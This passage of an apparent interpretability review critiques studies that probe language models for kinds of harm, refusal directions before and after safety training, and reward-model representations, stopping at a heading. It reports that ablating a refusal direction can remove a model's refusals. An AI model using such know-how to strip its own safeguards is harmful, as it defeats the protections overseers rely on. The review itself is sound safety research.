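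These accuracies don't show whether the model separates one harm from another. Every probe compared a single subcategory with the same ten safe prompts, so none compared two harms, such as fraud and weapons. All 55 probes could succeed by detecting the same general difference between CatQA and Alpaca.

The words that most strongly activated the probes suggest that this happened to some extent. Shah and colleagues ran the probes on 300 prompts from a dataset of toxic text and listed the ten highest-scoring words for several subcategories. The lists for weapons and data theft share nine words, including "Halifax", "spokesman" and "the". The remaining word is "terrorism" for weapons and "hardware" for data theft. Because the probes learned from every token, an ordinary word such as "the" counted as a harmful example whenever it appeared in a harmful prompt.

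The researchers' own clustering also indicates that the differences among the 55 weight vectors had little to do with CatQA's eleven categories. They grouped the vectors by similarity and compared the groups with the categories, using a measure that is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance. The average over all layers was 0.0003, and the highest value for any layer was 0.072.

### Why the probe weights are nearly one-dimensional

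The study's main geometric finding is that the 55 weight vectors lie almost along a single line. In all but one layer, one direction accounted for at least 95% of their total squared length. The researchers conclude that harmfulness occupies a very low-dimensional space.

The shared safe prompts make such a result more likely. The following calculation is not the researchers' own. Suppose that each probe's weights equal the difference between its harmful average and the safe average, and that this difference is d + s. Here d is the same for all subcategories and has length D, while s is specific to one subcategory and has length 1. Suppose also that d and all the specific parts are perpendicular to one another. One direction then accounts for a share of

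(55D² + 1) / (55D² + 55)

of the total squared length. If D is 0, so that the probes have nothing in common, the share is 1/55, or about 2%. If D is 1, it is 51%. If D is 5, it is 96%.

The vector d combines general harmfulness with anything else that distinguishes ten Alpaca prompts from CatQA questions, such as their length, phrasing and everyday subjects, and the calculation can't separate them. A probe trained directly to distinguish fraud questions from weapons questions would avoid this problem, because d would cancel out and the weights would be the difference between the part specific to fraud and the part specific to weapons.

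The harms could still be decodable, as in the three-coordinate network. Even when D is 5, the specific parts remain perpendicular, and a classifier could use them to separate all 55 subcategories if activations varied little within each one.

This kind of comparison is still common. For example, *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) studies probes for malicious prompts on 13 benchmarks and scores all of them against the same pool of benign prompts.

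### Other directions and the risk of leakage

Shah and colleagues also removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probes were still about 87% accurate, so the researchers suggest that each subcategory may have a more complex representation than one direction can capture.

That could be true, but the accuracy may partly come from how they split the data. They used 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, without saying whether they split it by prompt or by token. If they split it by token, tokens from one prompt could appear in both the training and test sets. Activations from the same prompt share its context, so a probe could learn to recognise the individual prompt instead of the harm.

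With only 20 prompts per probe, a proper split by prompt would leave about two for testing, and accuracy would probably vary a lot between subcategories. The even results across 55 subcategories fit a split by token better, though they don't prove it. If tokens from the same prompt did appear in both the training and test sets, that would explain the high accuracy of the second probes, because removing one direction leaves thousands of others that could identify 20 prompts.

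Llorente-Saguer ran a similar test with 100 prompts on each side, using separate prompts for fitting and evaluation. After removing the harm direction and fitting a new one, the average ranking score across four chat models fell to 0.598, and two of the models scored close to chance. This result holds for one way of summarising a prompt's activations. Another way, applied at the same layer, gave a harm direction about 73 degrees from the first, and both directions could detect harm. Whether harm seems to have one direction or many therefore depends partly on how researchers summarise the activations.

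There is also little sign that the model relies on the directions in Shah and colleagues' study. Removing all 55 at once raised the number of safe replies to 100 harmful prompts from 89 to 91. But the new probes show that similar information remained after the removal, so the model could still be using it.

### Wording that can stand in for harm

Probes for harm often respond to features of the text that merely accompany harm in the training data. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on the activations of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models. The probes were more than 98% accurate on test prompts from the same datasets as the training prompts, but a classifier that only counted words and short phrases usually scored above 95%.

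The probes did much worse on new datasets. A probe for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 99.5% to 29.0% on one set of harmful prompts and 41.7% on another. Several probes scored below 1%, which is worse than if they had learned nothing and suggests that they had learned a cue that led to wrong labels on the new data. Grammatical form is one plausible cue, because the harmful training prompts were mostly questions and the harmless ones were instructions, while many of the new harmful prompts were also instructions.

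To test for this kind of cue, the researchers had a language model replace the harmful content while keeping the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these harmless requests correctly, labelling the rest as harmful. When a language model rephrased the harmless requests, accuracy rose to 83% to 100%. Individual words also affected the probes, which misclassified 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process.

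When Wang and colleagues asked the models directly whether prompts were safe, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time, even on datasets where the probes had failed. The probes' failures are therefore evidence about how researchers trained the probes, not about whether the models can recognize harm. A probe can learn phrasing instead of harm if phrasing separates its training examples equally well.

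This problem is worse when a probe is meant to distinguish kinds of harm, because a request about fraud and a request about weapons almost never share a topic, while a harmful request and a harmless one can.

### Control tasks

A probe can also learn a task by itself, using activations only to identify which word or prompt it has been given. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed a way to measure this using probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so a probe could succeed only by memorising which tag belonged to which word.

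They defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. The table shows their results for two kinds of probe. The second has a hidden layer, so it can learn more complicated rules.

| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the more powerful one is also very good at memorising random tags, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe memorised a lot. Reducing the more powerful probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points.

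Selectivity can also change which layer seems to represent a property best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small advantage in accuracy may come from information about which word is present.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task of this kind is unlike real language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so the best possible strategy is pure memorisation. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly a probe can encode the labels. This measure accounts for the effort needed to learn the task, and researchers do not need to tune the probe for selectivity.

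In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained a six-layer probe with 12.6 million parameters to detect harm from Llama 3.1 8B's activations. Its F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms, were 99%, 83% and 84% on three datasets. They conclude that the model organises safety information in a linearly separable form, but a six-layer probe can learn highly nonlinear rules, and they report neither a linear probe nor a control task for comparison. Two of the datasets label 14 and 12 kinds of harm, which they merged into a single "unsafe" label, so the results don't show whether the model separates those kinds.

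The right control depends on what a probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an activation taken from a model's written reasoning will help the model solve a task. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising an activation's position. One control therefore gives all activations from the same position the same random label. A second control shuffles the real labels within each position. The real probes beat the second control in all 50 cases at the main layers.

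A similar control would settle whether leakage occurred in Shah and colleagues' experiment. A researcher would give each of a probe's 20 prompts a random label, apply that label to all of the prompt's tokens, and retrain the probe. A flat boundary can almost always separate 20 points in a space with thousands of dimensions, whatever their labels. If tokens from the same prompt appeared in both training and testing, the probe could score well even on these random labels.

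Testing a probe on shuffled labels can't show whether it has learned topic instead of harm. The Qwen probe described at the start did no better than guessing on shuffled harm labels, so it had not merely fitted noise. But shuffling breaks the labels' link to topic as well as to harm, so a probe that responded only to topic would also do no better than guessing.

### Requests matched by topic

The best control for topic is a harmless request on the same subject. In the invented network with one coordinate for harmfulness and one for topic, a question about tax refunds would have the activation (0, 1), and one about rifle storage would have (0, −1). A probe on the second coordinate would separate fraud from weapons perfectly, but it would also separate these two harmless questions. Subtracting each harmless question from its harmful partner gives (2, 0) for both fraud and weapons, so the cosine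 similarity between the two differences is 1, compared with 0.6 when using the general harmless prompts.

A convincing test would therefore train a classifier to distinguish kinds of harm and then apply it to harmless requests matched to the harmful ones. The Qwen probe distinguished kinds of harm but had no matched harmless requests. Park and colleagues had matched requests but used them for steering, not to classify kinds of harm. *HarmThoughts* (2026) reports distinct directions for categories of harmful behaviour, but in models' written reasoning, not in users' requests.

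Park and colleagues' study still comes closest to answering the question. They built 100 matched pairs for each of CatQA's eleven categories and measured activations at the end of the instruction, as Zhao and colleagues had. If real models worked like the invented network, all eleven harmfulness directions would be the same. Subtracting the general direction from each would leave only noise, and adding these residuals to harmless requests would have no consistent effect.

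Some residuals did have a consistent effect. The researchers used a version of the reply-inversion test to measure how often each one made a harmless instruction seem harmful. The residuals for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence had the largest effects in Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The eleven categories also ranked very similarly across models, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.97 (1 means the same order), which noise would not produce. This result also fits the earlier finding that the directions for hate and adult content were equally good at making hateful requests seem harmless.

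The categories closest to fraud and weapons gave weaker results. The residuals for illegal activity and physical harm, which both include weapons, had small positive effects. Those for fraud and economic harm had little or no effect, so they seem to mainly represent the subject of the request. Most of what makes a fraud request seem harmful may therefore lie in the general direction that fraud shares with other harms.

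The effects on refusal were less consistent between models, with rank correlations from 0.59 to 0.80. The residual for adult content caused the most refusals in Gemma and Qwen but ranked fifth in Llama. The models may represent similar differences between harms but respond to them differently, perhaps because their developers trained them on different examples of refusal.

Even matched pairs don't remove topic completely. One harmful prompt asks for a plan to grow illegal cannabis indoors, and its nearly identical partner replaces the cannabis with heirloom tomatoes. The residual for illegal activity may still contain some of the difference between cannabis and tomatoes.

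## Models compared before and after safety training

Nearly all the evidence on how models distinguish kinds of harm comes from finished chat models, so it can't show whether safety training created or weakened those distinctions. Researchers can investigate this by comparing a chat model with its *base model*, the version that has had only pretraining.

Later training can also change the direction that separates two kinds of harm without erasing the distinction between them. Suppose a base model's activations are (1, 0) for fraud requests and (−1, 0) for weapons requests, and chat training changes them to (0, 1) and (0, −1). A probe fitted to the base model's first coordinate now outputs 0 for both, but a new probe on the second coordinate separates them perfectly, so a changed direction is not evidence of lost information.

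### Moral content in OLMo-3

The research institute Ai2 published checkpoints of its OLMo-3 7B model from pretraining and each later stage. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), a single-author preprint from September, uses 25 of them to track the model's representation of morality.

It used three collections of text: stories about moral choices, fables, and statements about everyday conduct. In each, it compared morally loaded passages (e.g. a driver stopping to help a fallen cyclist) with neutral ones (e.g. a driver slowing down near a cyclist). The difference between the two groups' average activations gave one direction per collection. Together, the three directions span a three-dimensional *moral subspace*.

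This subspace formed early. After 1,000 training steps, its cosine similarity to its form at the end of pretraining was 0.869, and this later rose to 0.999. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated it by about 40 degrees (a cosine similarity of 0.757). Preference training and reinforcement learning barely moved it further. A probe for moral content was 100% accurate at every checkpoint.

A probe that always scores 100% can't reveal a partial loss of the moral distinction. Reblitz-Richardson calls the change a single rigid rotation, but one cosine can't show whether the angles between the three directions stayed the same. Still, the results are good evidence that later training reoriented the distinction rather than removing it.

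### A mostly new refusal direction

Refusal changed much more. Reblitz-Richardson used the same harmful and harmless requests to compute one direction in the base model and another in the chat model. The two directions had a cosine of 0.155, an angle of about 81 degrees. This cosine is about twice what random directions with a similar spread would likely reach, so the base model had a weak precursor of the refusal direction. The precursor stabilized late in pretraining without getting closer to the chat model's direction.

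The study contrasts this 0.155 with the moral subspace's 0.999, which was measured between two points in pretraining. The moral figure from base model to chat model is 0.757. The moral directions are also averaged over the words of a passage, whereas the refusal directions are taken from a template marker just before the reply. A base model has probably learned little about that marker, so some of the difference may reflect the role the marker acquires in chat training.

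Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found that the direction separating true from false statements in Llama 3.1 8B was much the same before and after chat training, but the refusal direction was not. Noise in the estimates probably doesn't explain such differences, because repeated estimates of a model's refusal direction in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) usually had cosine similarities above 0.9 with each other.

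### Refusal before safety training

In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and their chat versions. The base models refused 48% of them on average, and the chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused about 3% of harmless requests.

In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, the chat model's refusal direction also controlled refusal in the base model. Adding it caused more refusals, and ablating it removed nearly all of them. The researchers concluded that chat training had strengthened a mechanism that was already there.

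However, both models were released after ChatGPT, so their pretraining text may have included chatbot refusals. Readers of the post also pointed out that Google filtered unsafe content from Gemma 2's pretraining data, and that Qwen's developers used synthetic text and instruction data for the next Qwen generation.

LLaMA 1 7B, whose web data predates ChatGPT, still refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt. Adding the base model's own refusal direction often made it respond that it didn't understand or couldn't help. Ablating refusal directions did not stop its refusals.

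A follow-up comment on the post reports a test of Pythia 12B, a base model trained on a public text collection. It refused 13% of harmful requests, but 100% when the prompt began by describing a helpful assistant. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so its refusals may partly come from predicting how an assistant in a dialogue would respond.

These findings seem to conflict with the low cosine in OLMo-3, and a short calculation, which is not the researchers' own, shows how far they really do. Let p be the base model's direction and r the chat model's, each with length 1, so that p·r = 0.155. Adding a vector of length L along r also adds 0.155L along p, so a long enough vector could make the base model refuse even if the directions are nearly perpendicular. Ablation is different. Removing r from p leaves

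p·(p − 0.155r) = 1 − 0.155² ≈ 0.976

or about 98% of the base model's signal along p. If the base models' refusals depended on p, and their directions were as far apart as OLMo's, ablating r should have done very little.

One explanation is that Qwen and Gemma kept more of their original refusal direction than OLMo did. Another is that the base models' refusals don't depend mainly on p, which comes from contrasting harmful and harmless requests and may mostly represent harmfulness. Du and colleagues, whose refusal experiments included both models, also found that the chat direction worked in base models but the base direction worked poorly in chat models. So chat training can create a largely new direction and still build on the base model's existing tendency to refuse.

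### Swapping activations between matched requests

None of these angles shows what information refusal depends on. Reblitz-Richardson tested this in OLMo-3 with *interchange*, which copies part of the activation from one request into the model's processing of another. The requests come in matched pairs, typically one for help embezzling an employer's funds and one for help handling those funds honestly.

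The test works as follows:

1. Record the model's activations for both requests.
2. Copy one request's activation into the other's run, but only the part that lies along a chosen set of moral directions.
3. Measure how far this moves the model along its refusal direction, and along a second direction that separates approving from disapproving moral judgements.
4. Divide each movement by the movement from swapping the whole activation.

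Reblitz-Richardson repeated this with wider and wider sets of directions along which moral and neutral texts differ.

| Moral directions swapped | Share of the full effect on moral judgement | Share of the full effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

The effect on judgement kept growing, while the effect on refusal levelled off after three directions. Swapping a single harmfulness direction, computed from the matched requests, produced 0.33 of the full effect on refusal, while swapping random directions produced almost none. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on whether a request is harmful, not on the wider moral content the model uses for judgement.

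An invented network with three coordinates gives nearly the same numbers. The first coordinate represents harm, the second represents other moral content, and the third represents something outside the moral directions. Suppose that two matched requests differ by 1 in every coordinate, and that

refusal = first + 3 × third

judgement = first + second + third

Swapping everything changes refusal by 4 and judgement by 3. Swapping only the first coordinate produces 1/4 of the full effect on refusal and 1/3 of that on judgement. Swapping the first two raises judgement's share to 2/3 but leaves refusal's share at 1/4, because refusal doesn't depend on the second coordinate.

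Refusal in this network depends mostly on the third coordinate, and the same seems true of OLMo-3. About 76% of the effect on refusal came from outside the 16 moral directions, and the harmfulness direction accounted for only about a third of the full effect. The result narrows down what refusal uses within the moral directions but doesn't fully explain refusal. The rest could include effects of the kind of harm, the topic or the wording.

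### How strong the interchange result is

The refusal figures come from 42 pairs, 23 from the original experiment and 19 from a replication. The study gives no confidence interval for the gap between judgement and refusal at each width. In a related comparison of the two effects, the gap was 0.21, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that about 140 pairs would settle the question.

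The 19 new pairs alone showed a gap in the same direction, but the result was inconclusive. They also tested only the refusal half of the comparison, because the judgement figures come from the same pairs in both experiments. The evidence that refusal levels off is therefore stronger than the evidence that it differs from judgement.

The comparison also measured position along a direction, not actual refusals. In a separate test with requests of increasing severity, OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of the most harmful ones, which left few refusals to study.

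Other models gave different results:

- **Llama 3.1 8B.** Swapping moral directions produced 0.85 of the full effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgement. The harmfulness direction alone produced 0.59 of the effect on refusal. Llama's refusals therefore seem to use moral content more broadly.
- **Qwen2.5 7B.** The moral directions produced 0.54 of the effect on refusal, compared with 0.38 for the harmfulness direction. Refusal seems to use more than one harmfulness direction, but 19 pairs were too few to show whether it uses less moral content than judgement does.
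- **GPT-OSS 20B.** The refusal direction was closer to harmfulness than to the rest of the moral subspace, with cosines of 0.49 and 0.13. This is only a correlation, because the study did not run the interchange test on this model.

The Llama figures come from an earlier stage of processing than OLMo's main results. At that stage, OLMo's figures were 0.43 for refusal and 0.53 for judgement, a much smaller gap than in the table. The contrast between the two models remains, but its size depends on the stage of processing measured.

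Ablation results also suggest that Llama differs from OLMo and Qwen. Removing Llama's refusal direction lowered its accuracy on moral judgements from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions barely changed it. In OLMo and Qwen, removing the refusal direction had no clear effect on moral judgement.

Reblitz-Richardson bases the causal claim on OLMo-3 alone and treats the other models as a consistency check. That claim is best read as a finding about one model, with Llama as a counterexample to any general rule.

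### Moral content and kinds of harm

A moral subspace separates a generous act from a neutral one, but it may not separate kinds of harm. A fraud request and a weapons request could lie in the same place within it if the model represents both as equally wrong. The harmfulness direction doesn't distinguish kinds of harm either, because it is an average over all the matched pairs, from embezzlement to toxins.

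Some related work comes closer to separating subclasses. Reblitz-Richardson cites an earlier analysis based on moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that divides morality into concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty. Directions for the different foundations had average cosine similarities of only 0.23 to 0.27, so the representations were related but distinct. However, these foundations are kinds of moral concern rather than categories of harmful request.

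The OLMo study therefore bears on fraud and weapons only indirectly. It shows that a model can still represent a distinction after safety training even when that distinction has little effect on its refusals. The same could be true of information about the kind of harm, but the study didn't test that.

### Looking for a separate safety subspace

If safety training leaves most of a model's knowledge in place, what it adds might be stored in a separate part of the network. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for such a part in five Llama and Qwen models, mainly by studying the weights.

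The researchers subtracted each base model's weights from the chat model's to find the directions in which the weights had changed most. They then trained the chat model further, on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of the resulting weight change that lay along those directions. If the directions were specific to safety, they should have mattered more for training on harmful answers than for training on mathematics.

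In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the directions mattered about equally for harmfulness and mathematics. In one comparison, they preserved roughly 46% of the increase in harmfulness and 43% of the gain in mathematics, while random directions preserved about 20% of each. These percentages are calculated from the published scores. The researchers conclude that the directions strongly affect learning in general.

Llama 2 7B fits that conclusion less well. In the same comparison, its directions preserved about 36% of the increase in harmfulness, compared with 10% for random directions. For mathematics, the figures were about 40% and 30%. The directions therefore had a larger advantage over random ones for harmful training, but they were not specific to it.

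The researchers also compared activations for mathematics problems with activations for two sets of harmful text. They found the main directions of variation in each set of activations and measured how much the subspaces spanned by those directions overlapped, from 0 if the subspaces were perpendicular to 1 if one contained the other. The two harmful sets did not always overlap more with each other than with mathematics.

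That measure can miss a perfect linear separation. Suppose harmful prompts have activations (3, 1) and (−3, 1), and mathematics prompts have (3, −1) and (−3, −1). In both groups, 90% of the total squared length lies along the first coordinate and 10% along the second, so their main directions are identical and the overlap is 1. A probe on the second coordinate still separates the groups without error. The activation results therefore don't support the researchers' conclusion that safety is "not linearly separable".

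As Ponkshe and colleagues note, their results are compatible with the single refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found. A direction can control refusal in one model even if it is not exclusive to safety and shifts during later training. The results are also compatible with the OLMo study, which found a mostly new refusal direction but did not test whether the weight changes that produced it also affect other abilities.

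### Harm probes on base and chat models

The most direct test is to train a probe on a base model and apply it unchanged to its successors. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) does this with four base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. Each had two successors, a chat model and a model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The probes learned to separate safe from unsafe prompts in XSTest, where both groups contain alarming words.

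The direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes worked about as well as before. Their ranking scores changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and by −0.015 to +0.053 on a separate set of prompts.

The geometry helps explain why. If two groups move apart in a direction at an angle θ to the probe's weights, the probe still measures cos θ of the distance between them. At 35 degrees, that is 82%, which is usually enough to keep most prompts in the same order.

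In the reasoning models, directions for 38 properties unrelated to safety rotated by similar amounts. The 40-degree rotation in OLMo-3 may therefore be a general effect of further training and have little to do with morality. Tsatsos also gave both models plain text without a chat template, so the input did not include a marker that the base model had not learned to use.

The probes' sensitivity to wording also transferred. They beat a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 on XSTest, but by as little as 0.03 on the separate set. They also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

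The study shows that a general distinction between safe and unsafe prompts exists before chat training and remains afterward. The labels did not specify the kind of harm, so a chat model could pass this test even if it no longer distinguished fraud from weapons.

Studies that do use harm categories have not made the same before-and-after comparison. Shah and colleagues trained their 55 probes on a chat model. Zhao and colleagues suggest that newer models separated the categories more clearly because they were more capable. But those were all chat models too, and they differed in both pretraining and safety training, so the comparison can't show which was responsible.

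*DANGERLENS* (2026) uses 100 prompts for each of eight kinds of hazard to compare Qwen1.5 models that received only safety training with models that received harmful training before safety training. This design can test whether the earlier harmful training leaves traces, but not whether safety training merges kinds of harm.

A direct test would be to train a classifier to distinguish fraud requests from weapons requests using a base model's representations, apply it unchanged to the chat model, and then train a second classifier on the chat model. If the first classifier failed on the chat model and the second succeeded, chat training would have changed where the model represents the distinction. If both did worse on the chat model than the first did on the base model, some of the distinction would probably have been lost or become harder to read with a linear classifier. The test would also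 need harmless requests on the same topics to check that the classifiers weren't just detecting topic.

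## Probing reward models for separate preferences

The gradient argument implies that a reward model's activations can retain details that don't affect its score, although training does nothing to preserve them. To check this directly, we can freeze a trained reward model and test whether a linear probe can recover qualities such as correctness and brevity from the activation that the reward head uses.

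### Six qualities and one frozen network

Huo and colleagues built MRMBench, a benchmark that probes reward models for separate preferences. Its six tasks cover harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The harmlessness task uses answers graded for harm from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). The other five tasks use answers graded from 0 to 4 on the quality being probed.

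Each task has a two-label and a three-label version. In the correctness task, the two-label version counts answers graded 3 or 4 as correct and the rest as incorrect, while the three-label version counts 3s as partially correct and only 4s as correct. For every task, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the frozen model's final activations for roughly 10,000 to 15,000 answers, then measured its accuracy on about 1,000 others.

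The study covered about 30 public models and several baselines. A probe on the reward model GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B was 90.9% accurate on two-label harmlessness, compared with 80.4% for LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct. A probe on RM-Gemma-2B, a smaller reward model, was less accurate on harmlessness than one on Gemma-2-2B (54.5% against 68.7%), but more accurate on the other five qualities.

Preference training may sharpen the distinctions it rewards and weaken the others, but this conclusion assumes that RM-Gemma-2B started from Gemma-2-2B and that its scores measure what its activations contain.

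Huo and colleagues link GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B to LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, but they group RM-Gemma-2B with Gemma-2-2B only by size. RM-Gemma-2B may instead come from the first generation of Gemma, which also had a 2-billion-parameter model. The paper's main text says the baselines had preference training, but an appendix says they had none. If the main text is right, none of these comparisons shows a model before and after preference training.

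### Scores that a constant guess would produce

The second assumption is probably false. RM-Gemma-2B's six two-label scores are 54.5, 71.7, 74.5, 72.5, 90.9 and 82.2. The scores of a 3-billion-parameter reward model from a different family are 54.5, 71.7, 74.5, 72.7, 91.1 and 82.2. UltraRM-13B has almost the same six scores, but five of them are in different columns, apparently because of an error in the table. Three unrelated networks are very unlikely to represent all six qualities to the same degree, but their scores would match if their probes gave every answer the most common label.

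The probes on RM-Gemma-2B may each have given every test answer the same label. This is an inference, because the published results don't include label counts for the test answers, but the three-label scores support it. The label "helpful" covers the same grades in both versions of its task, and RM-Gemma-2B scored 71.7% in both. "Harmless" also covers the same answers in both versions of its task, but RM-Gemma-2B scored 54.5% with two labels and 45.5% with three. These scores add up to exactly 100%, as they would if one probe labeled every answer "harmful" and the other labeled every answer "harmless".

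The table compares the two-label scores with the rates that a constant guess seems to achieve.

| Quality | Constant guess | LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.5 | 80.4 | 90.9 | 68.7 | 54.5 |
| Helpfulness | 71.7 | 66.3 | 71.1 | 60.1 | 71.7 |
| Correctness | 74.5 | 69.4 | 72.6 | 58.8 | 74.5 |
| Coherence | 72.6 | 67.0 | 69.9 | 64.9 | 72.5 |
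| Complexity | 90.9 | 89.1 | 91.1 | 88.4 | 90.9 |
| Verbosity | 82.2 | 79.1 | 82.2 | 74.2 | 82.2 |

RM-Gemma-2B's results are therefore no evidence that preference training weakened its representation of harmlessness or strengthened the other five. By contrast, GPM's harmlessness score is 36 points above the constant rate for harmlessness, although it happens to equal the constant rate for complexity.

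GPM's gains of 2.0 to 4.8 points on the other five qualities are also doubtful. They raise its accuracy only to about that of always guessing the same label, so its probes may just have chosen the common label more often. The baselines fall below that level partly because the training and test answers differ. In the helpfulness task, about 58% of the training answers are labeled "helpful", compared with apparently 72% of the test answers. This difference can reduce the accuracy of a probe that responds to the content of an answer.

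A score at the constant rate doesn't prove that a probe found nothing, either. Suppose that 90.9% of answers are basic and the rest are expert. A probe that recognises half of the expert answers and mislabels 5% of the basic ones is right on

0.909 × 0.95 + 0.091 × 0.5 ≈ 0.909

or 90.9% of them, the same as one that calls everything basic. A ranking score like the one for the Qwen probe would have told the two apart.

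In the two-label version, no model beats the apparent accuracy of a constant guess by more than 0.3 points on coherence, complexity or verbosity (ignoring UltraRM's misplaced scores). The best scores for helpfulness and correctness, 75.3% and 77.2%, are only about 3 points above a constant guess. The three-label version offers somewhat better evidence for verbosity and complexity. One model reached 70.1% on verbosity, where a constant guess seems to give about 62%, and another reached 69.0% on complexity, where a constant guess seems to give about 53%. For coherence, the best three-label score is 72.6%, no better than a constant guess.

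### Sharpened and weakened distinctions

There is fairly good evidence that preference training sharpens how models represent harmlessness. All eleven of the benchmark's 8-billion-parameter reward models with Llama 3 or Llama 3.1 in their names beat the corresponding Llama baseline on two-label harmlessness, by 4.4 to 12.1 points. The names are only weak evidence of which exact model each one was trained from, but such a consistent gain would be surprising if preference training had no effect.

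This gain doesn't necessarily mean that the models represent harmlessness separately from the score. If the comparisons usually favour the safer answer, training pushes safe and unsafe answers apart along w, the direction that the reward head uses. A probe could then do well using only the score. Training a new probe after removing w from the activations would show how much other information about harmlessness remains, but the benchmark doesn't include that test.

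RewardModel-Mistral-7B-for-DPA-v1 is the best candidate for a weakened distinction. It scored 62.8% on two-label harmlessness, compared with 68.6% for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, and its scores don't match the constant rates. But the apparent loss disappears on the three-label task, where the two models scored 72.2% and 72.0%.

Both models also did better with three labels than with two, which is odd because merging labels can't make a correct prediction wrong. Any three-label classifier can therefore be turned into a two-label one that is at least as accurate. RM-Mistral-7B, another reward model, scored 79.3% with three labels and 67.3% with two. If both versions used the same test answers, the two-label probe was at least 12 points less accurate than a probe on the same activations could have been.

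Short training may explain this. Each probe made one pass through its data in batches of 128, with a learning rate of at most 0.00005. For the harmlessness task, this gives about 95 updates. A probe can learn faster from larger activations, so some of the differences between models may reflect the scale of their activations. Scale could also affect the researchers' finding that the top layer gave better results than earlier ones, since activations usually grow with depth.

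Preference training probably makes harmlessness easier for probes to read, but MRMBench contains no reliable example of it weakening another distinction. Such a loss could have gone unnoticed, because most of the probes scored too close to a constant guess to reveal one.

### Probe scores and later training

Huo and colleagues also tested whether the probe scores predict how useful a reward model is. They trained ten reward models, using two Llama models and five amounts of preference data from 50,000 to 400,000 comparisons. They then used each reward model to train the same language model and measured how often judges preferred its answers to the original model's.

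For each of the six qualities, the probe's three-label accuracy correlated with the language model's win rate on that quality at above 0.8. The average probe score correlated with the overall win rate at 0.89. Two benchmarks that test whether a reward model picks the better of two answers correlated less strongly, at 0.78 for RM-Bench and 0.34 for RewardBench.

These correlations suggest that the probe scores could help in choosing a reward model, but they don't show that the six qualities are separate. More data and a larger starting model probably improve a reward model in every respect. If so, the ten models would rank in roughly the same order on any quality, and a verbosity probe might predict harmlessness almost as well as a harmlessness probe. The researchers report correlations only for matching pairs, such as verbosity with verbosity.

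### Distance from typical answers

The same study proposes a way to tell which qualities a reward model relies on for a particular answer. The researchers first group validation answers by label, such as harmful and harmless, and compute a *centroid*, or typical activation, for each group. They then measure how far a new answer's activation h lies from each centroid c:

d = |h − c|

They interpret a small distance to the harmlessness centroids as a sign that the reward depends heavily on harmlessness.

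The formula does not support that interpretation, because it leaves out the reward head. Suppose w is (1, 0) and a centroid is (2, 0). Answers with activations (2, 0) and (2, 10) both have a reward of 2, but their distances from the centroid are 0 and 10. The two answers differ only in a direction that does not affect the reward.

Filtering by distance did help in a practical test. While training a language model with one of their reward models, the researchers discarded any answer that was too far from every centroid, because they considered its reward less trustworthy. The resulting model's win rate was 62.5%, compared with 57.3% for ordinary training and 54.3% when they discarded the same number of answers at random. Each figure comes from a single training run. An appendix gives slightly different win rates for distance filtering and ordinary training, 63.5% and 57.4%, and a range of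 59.6% to 63.5% across five distance thresholds.

Another result in the appendix suggests that the gain has little to do with separate preferences. The win rate was still 63.0% with only one centroid per quality, the average activation across all of its labels. Such a centroid can't distinguish harmful from harmless answers or short from long ones, so most of the benefit seems to come from ignoring rewards for unusual answers.

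### Safety features in a reward model

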